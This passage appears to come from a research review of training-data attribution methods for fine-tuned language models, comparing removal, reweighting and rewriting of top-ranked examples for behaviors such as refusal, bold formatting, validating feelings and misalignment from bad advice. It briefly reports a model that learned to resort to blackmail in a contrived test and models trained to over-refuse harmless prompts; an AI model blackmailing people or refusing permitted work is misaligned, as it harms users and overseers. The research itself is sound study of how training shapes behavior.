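The correction would not help with the ten similar transcripts, though. In that example $f$ is linear, so $H_f$ is zero, and the error comes from the estimate of how far the parameters move. An earlier correction to that estimate gave unstable results in Heo and colleagues' tests.

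Interactions between examples also matter when researchers train only on the top-ranked ones. Heo and colleagues chose 5 percent of a pool of about 270,000 fine-tuning examples for each of seven tasks and trained Llama-3.1-8B on them. The average score was 63.0 with random selection and 57.3 with the examples that had the highest individual influence. On the math problems of GSM8K, the scores were 47 and 19 percent. When they instead added examples one at a time, using the pair term to penalize overlap with those already chosen, the average rose to 66.9. Both influence-based selections used the same individual scores, so most of the damage came from ignoring redundancy.

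On bad advice, by contrast, the top-ranked 5 percent produced more misalignment than a random 5 percent. One likely reason is that the bad-advice examples all teach much the same lesson, so a narrow selection loses little. The same redundancy would limit the effect of removal. Without the top 20 percent, the model still trains on 4,720 pieces of bad career advice, so the 5-point drop measures what the top examples add to the others and probably understates their effect alone. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't detect interactions between examples. One could look for them by adding up the predicted effects for larger and larger removals and seeing where the measured misalignment rate starts to fall faster than the sum.

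## Behaviors that survive the removal of top-ranked documents

In the bad-advice experiments, every training example pushes the model in roughly the same direction. Rosser and Lee instead ran removal tests on an ordinary fine-tuning mixture. For six of the seven behaviors they studied, removing the top-ranked documents generally did no better than removing random ones.

### Seven behaviors and one exception

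They started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had completed pretraining and mid-training, a stage of 100 billion tokens that concentrates on math, code, instruction following and written-out reasoning. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1 percent sample of the data that OLMo's developers use for the next stage. About 49 percent of the resulting model's answers passed as usable replies from an assistant, compared with 14.5 percent before the fine-tuning and 98 percent for the developers' own fine-tuned model.

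The seven behaviors were:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers that favor the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers to the 100 questions for each behavior. Rosser and Lee then ranked all the training examples with four kinds of score. The first was EK-FAC. The second was a linear probe trained on answers that a larger OLMo model wrote to get the highest or lowest score on the rubric. The third compared the activation shift that fine-tuning caused on each training document with the average shift on prompts that bring out the behavior. For the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash read every document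 and rated how strongly it might encourage the behavior.

The researchers removed the top 10 percent of documents in each ranking, and in a second round the top 25 percent, and retrained from the same starting model. Only refusal fell clearly further than it did after random removal, and the probe's and judge model's rankings reduced it most. Removing the probe's top documents also seemed to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but this is not evidence that the probe found the right documents, because that retrained model scored like the original mid-trained model on all the other behaviors too and had apparently failed to become much of an assistant.

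A further experiment on the both-sides habit removed more and more data in steps, using the judge's ranking. The behavior declined as the training set shrank, but it declined just as fast when documents were removed at random.

Rosser and Lee also tested whether adding documents could produce refusal. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone did not make the model refuse more. When they added the 25 percent of documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal, refusal returned, at a higher rate than in the model trained with only the top 10 percent removed. So those documents are enough to produce refusal, and removing them reduces it.

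### Feelings, code and bold text

Removing the top 10 percent of training documents, as ranked by any of the four scores, did not make the model tell users less often that their feelings are valid, even though few documents contain such language. Only about 0.2 percent of the documents, or 50 out of 25,000, contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", and only 1.2 percent contain the word "feeling" at all. The 2,500 documents removed each time could have included all of these and many near misses.

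Rosser and Lee also trained one model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Both models presented both sides of political questions and leaned liberal. They also used bold formatting and validated feelings, but less strongly. This experiment doesn't depend on any attribution score, since it removes whole categories of data. If coding problems alone can produce a liberal lean, no method could have eliminated the lean by finding and removing the political documents.

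They could intervene even more directly on bold formatting, because the double asterisks that mark it are easy to find. When they stripped the asterisks from the training data, the share of answers that used bold did not fall. This is their strangest result, because a model that trains on thousands of answers without bold should learn to use less of it, even if the documents presumably kept their headings and lists, which may be enough to suggest a heavily formatted style. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

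### A control with known harmful examples

To check whether the scores could work at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each score, they used it to remove half of the mixture, retrained the model, and sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions.

| Half removed by | Risky examples left | Harmless examples left | Misalignment rate |
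| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 2,981 | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 1,942 | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 163 | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge and the probe clearly work here, so a general inability to recognize documents doesn't explain their failure on the broad behaviors. EK-FAC did little better than random removal. It left fewer risky examples in the data than the activation score did, yet the resulting misalignment rate was twice as high. Either the examples it left were more damaging, or the difference is partly due to chance.

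Paulo and colleagues got better results from gradients on wrong career advice, where EK-FAC lowered misalignment from 45 to 40 percent and beat the WildGuard classifier. Relative to random removal, though, the two results are similar. The rate fell by about 11 percent in the career-advice experiment and 13 percent in Rosser and Lee's control, although Rosser and Lee removed half of the data and Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth.

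Sampling noise could explain much of the remaining disagreement. With 800 answers per model, the 1.8-point gap between EK-FAC and random removal is about one standard error, without counting variation between training runs. The control gives a single rate for each condition, while Paulo and colleagues averaged over 12 runs. The control is therefore good evidence that the probe and the judge beat random removal, by 11 and 14 points respectively, but it doesn't rule out a moderate advantage for EK-FAC.

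Chance in the retraining doesn't explain, though, why EK-FAC separated the two kinds of data less well than it separated Paulo and colleagues' mixture of good and bad advice, where it reached an AUC of 0.92. Of the 6,000 documents it removed, 70.8 percent were risky advice, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.78 if the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread.

Two design differences could be responsible. Paulo and colleagues centered the judge's scores within each question, while Rosser and Lee describe their EK-FAC query as a set of target answers, with no comparison answers to subtract. Rosser and Lee also took their harmless data from a general chat dataset, whereas the good and bad advice in Paulo and colleagues' study covered the same subjects in the same style. A query that still contains the general features of a chat answer would give high scores to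 ordinary chat data. Rerunning the control with centered scores would test this and require no new data.

### Interchangeable documents

The removals may have failed because many documents each contribute a little to the behavior and can substitute for one another. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* warns that influence functions may miss this kind of redundancy. The bad-advice data was also redundant, since a random 5 percent of it produced as much misalignment as the full dataset.

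Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* compares removal with a stronger intervention, replacing the answers in the training data. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data, once with answers written by a newer Gemini model and once with the answers OLMo's developers had used. Only the model trained on Gemini's answers picked up two traits: doubting that the year was really 2026, and often resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

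The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, they took the 734 prompts where either answer mentions a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either answer involves role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to just those prompts with OLMo's removed the trait, but dropping them from the data had almost no effect. Using Gemini's answers on those prompts and OLMo's everywhere else was enough to produce the trait.

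A small model shows how this can happen. In the earlier example of ten similar transcripts, deleting one lowers the parameter $\theta$ by only 0.009, from about 0.91. Now keep the transcript but rewrite it so that it pulls $\theta$ toward $-1$ instead of 1. Together with the penalty that pulls $\theta$ toward 0, the nine others and the rewritten one give

$$9(\theta - 1) + (\theta + 1) + \theta = 0, \qquad \theta = \tfrac{8}{11} \approx 0.73,$$

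a drop of 0.18. Rewriting one transcript has 20 times the effect of deleting it, and more than deleting seven. Deletion leaves the other transcripts to teach the same lesson unopposed, while a rewritten one argues against them.

So the date prompts can matter a great deal even though removing them changes nothing. Google DeepMind's researchers say that related behavior makes up for the removed prompts, but they don't know whether it comes from milder examples of the trait or from a more general character implied by the remaining answers. Blackmail seemed to have especially many sources, since Gemini's answers to 89 safety-related prompts, less than 1 percent of the data, were enough to increase it.

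Redundancy fits Rosser and Lee's removal results well, including the both-sides curve that fell equally fast under targeted and random removal. It is harder to reconcile with the result of removing the asterisks that mark bold text. If a model learns bold formatting from the documents that contain it, removing bold from all of them should have prevented that learning, however many there were.

### An assistant character that already exists

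Rosser and Lee favor the explanation that most of these behaviors were already present after mid-training as part of an assistant character, or several. Fine-tuning on almost any conversations with an assistant would then bring out that character. The mid-training data included Tülu 3, a fine-tuning dataset that the developers also used to build part of the later mixture, so the model had seen many similar answers before the experiment.

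They tested this by helping the mid-trained model act as an assistant without further training. In one test they started its reasoning with "Okay, ", and in another they kept only the answers that passed as usable replies. Together, these steps moved the mid-trained model closer to the fine-tuned one on every behavior and closed the gap entirely on some. A fair-sized gap remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, which are also the three behaviors that training on code brought out least.

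They also took answers from the developers' fine-tuned model, cut them off just before the behavior appeared, and had both models continue. The mid-trained model usually showed the behavior too, except for refusal and validating feelings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any language model will tend to continue the style of the text it is given. The test shows that the mid-trained model can produce the behavior, but not how often it would do so without the start of the fine-tuned model's answer.

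Starting from the pretrained model, before mid-training, is a better test because fine-tuning then has to supply more of the character. With four times as much training, that model also became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviors. Rosser and Lee repeated the removals for two of these behaviors, presenting both sides and validating feelings. Targeted removal worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings at 10 percent removal, and training on a single kind of data reproduced the behaviors less fully. Both changes fit the explanation. However, models that scored lower on a behavior often scored lower as assistants too, so removal may have worked better partly because the models learned less overall.

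The explanation doesn't account for the validation of feelings. According to Rosser and Lee's tests, fine-tuning taught the mid-trained model to do this, yet the behavior survived the removal of the top-ranked documents. Only refusal was both newly taught and removable. Perhaps refusals are more distinctive, so fewer other documents can substitute for them, but the experiments don't test that.

A pre-existing character also can't explain all the results of Google DeepMind's swaps. With the same pretrained model and the same prompts, whether the model became confused about dates depended on who wrote the answers, so that part of its character was not fixed before fine-tuning. A third trait, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says an answer is wrong, hardly depended on who wrote the answers, so a pre-existing character may explain some traits and not others.

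### Errors in the scores

A behavior could also survive the removal of top-ranked documents because the documents' scores were wrong, and the control makes this a real possibility for EK-FAC. Li and colleagues found that gradient methods often missed the harmful examples in a fine-tuning set, and they offer three reasons for this.

Fine-tuning with LoRA tends to give a curvature matrix $H$ that is zero in most directions. In these flat directions, the curvature correction $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $\lambda$ is the damping constant, only scales gradients by $1/\lambda$, but it can have a larger effect in the few curved directions. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it multiplies the gradient by 10 in a flat direction and by $1/10.1 \approx 0.1$ in a direction with curvature 10. If the gradients lie mostly in the curved directions, the correction changes the ranking a great deal.

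The second reason is that nobody can be sure when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradient methods had low and unstable accuracy at every stage tested. The third is that changes in parameters may not correspond to changes in behavior. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples and on harmful ones moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful examples undid its safety training. However, that comparison ignores the direction of the change, which influence scores depend on.

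Comparing activations worked much better in the same tests. When 8 percent of the data was harmful, this method ranked a harmful example first for 98 percent of test prompts on Llama 2 and 96 percent on Mistral. Activations had a similar advantage over EK-FAC in Rosser and Lee's control.

Rosser and Lee's judge scores may also be unreliable. They prompted Gemini to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as excessive compliance, deference to authority and hedging. These could plausibly encourage a model to validate feelings, but they have little to do with bold text. Still, nearly the same prompt found 97.3 percent of the risky financial advice.

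Bad scores cannot be the main explanation for the broad behaviors. Four different methods failed on the same six behaviors, though three of them had clearly worked on the control. Above all, training on code alone, which involved no scores, produced most of the behaviors.

### Small effects and few answers

The experiments would also miss a modest effect, because each behavior's score comes from 100 answers. If each answer were scored yes or no and about half were yes, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 7 points. Comparing the models question by question would reduce this error, and differences between training runs would increase it. The 5-point drop in the career-advice experiment would be indistinguishable from noise in one such comparison.

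With 100 answers, a failed removal means that the top 10 percent of documents don't account for most of the behavior, but they may still contribute more than random ones. Across many comparisons, even a small real effect should make targeted removal do slightly better than random removal more often than not. Rosser and Lee report that it often did worse. However, the comparisons aren't independent, because all four methods for one behavior share a random baseline, and a baseline that did well by chance could make all of them look bad.

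Collecting more answers would be a relatively easy improvement because it requires no new training. Doing more training runs would be harder, since retraining took more time and money than all the scoring methods, and one sequence of removals for one behavior took over two hours.

### Rewriting the selected examples

Luo and colleagues asked whether the selected documents were the wrong ones or whether removing them was the wrong intervention. They ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention, using the average likelihood of abstaining answers as the measurement function. They took the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking, or 2.5 percent of the data, and did one of four things:

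1. delete them
2. double their weight in training
3. replace their responses with an abstention, such as a statement that the model can't verify the premises of the question
4. replace their responses with an eager statement of compliance

The researchers retrained four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, keeping the order of the data fixed, and applied the same changes to random sets of examples for comparison.

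Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention. The rate sometimes moved opposite to the prediction, and neither changing the weights further nor selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600 produced a consistent trend. Rewriting the examples moved abstention in the intended direction in every model, and the effect generally grew as more were rewritten. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

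| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten to abstain | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Replacing responses with compliant ones lowered the abstention rate, again by more than the same change to random examples. The models that abstained more also declined somewhat more questions that they could have answered. But abstention rose most on questions with no known answer or with a false premise, the two kinds that made up most of the query, and much less on questions that lacked necessary context.

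Results for refusing harmful requests were similar in OLMo2-7B, but the top-ranked examples outperformed random ones less consistently. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety score was 84 percent with the original data. It fell to 42 percent when the top-ranked examples were rewritten to comply, and to 63 percent when random ones were. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples lowered the score as much as rewriting the top-ranked ones, and more than rewriting the bottom-ranked ones. Rewriting the top-ranked examples to refuse lowered the score from 52 to 25 percent on a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

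### Leverage is not influence

These results show that the ranking finds examples with leverage, meaning places in the training data where a different response would change the model a great deal. They don't confirm the influence scores, as Luo and colleagues themselves point out. An influence score predicts what happens when the original response gets more or less weight. For a small change, replacing the response $y_i$ to instruction $x_i$ with a new one, $\tilde y_i$, changes the measurement function by about

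$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(I_f(x_i, \tilde y_i) - I_f(x_i, y_i)\Big).$$

The ranking uses only $I_f(x_i, y_i)$, the score of each example with its original response, so rewriting the selected examples can look just as successful when the influence estimates are wrong. Suppose a top-ranked example has an original score of 1, a bottom-ranked one has $-1$, and an abstaining response would score 9 on either instruction. Up to the factor $1/N$, rewriting changes $f$ by 8 and 10, respectively. If a random example scores 0 and its abstaining version scores 4, rewriting it changes $f$ by only 4. If the original scores of the top- and bottom-ranked examples were errors and both true values were 0, rewriting each would change $f$ by 9, still more than twice the change for the random example.

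The selected examples share a subject, whether they rank at the top or the bottom. One top-ranked example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland and gets a refusal. One bottom-ranked example asks whether two pieces of music are similar, "or not something you know", and gets a confident comparison. Either prompt could naturally be used to teach abstention. Luo and colleagues found that examples from both ends of the ranking lie unusually far along an internal direction for unanswerable questions. In OLMo2-1B, ranking by the absolute value of the influence score at first worked about as well for rewriting as the usual signed ranking, but the signed ranking eventually reduced abstention more.

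The signs of the scores also differ between models. Between 12 and 15 percent of the examples at the bottom of Gemma's ranking are at the top of each of the other models' rankings, compared with the 2.5 percent expected by chance. So Gemma's scores predict that these examples reduce abstention, while another model's scores predict that they increase it. This could reflect a real difference between the models, but such a difference would not prevent any of them from learning abstention from a rewritten response.

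EK-FAC influence scores evidently contain useful information about where to intervene, beyond relevance to the subject. Luo and colleagues also selected examples by that internal direction alone. Rewriting these examples to comply worked about as well as rewriting those chosen by influence scores, but rewriting them to abstain worked much less well, probably because many already contained an abstention. In OLMo2-1B, influence scores also outperformed gradient cosine, TRAK, the loss and several other ways of choosing examples.

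Deleting and doubling documents test the estimate more directly, and the results gave it little support. Both changes are much larger than the infinitesimal one in the derivation. Deletion also left 97.5 percent of the data in place, so redundancy could hide its effect even if every individual score were right. Redundancy is a less convincing explanation for the doubling result, since doubling should at least have moved abstention in the predicted direction.
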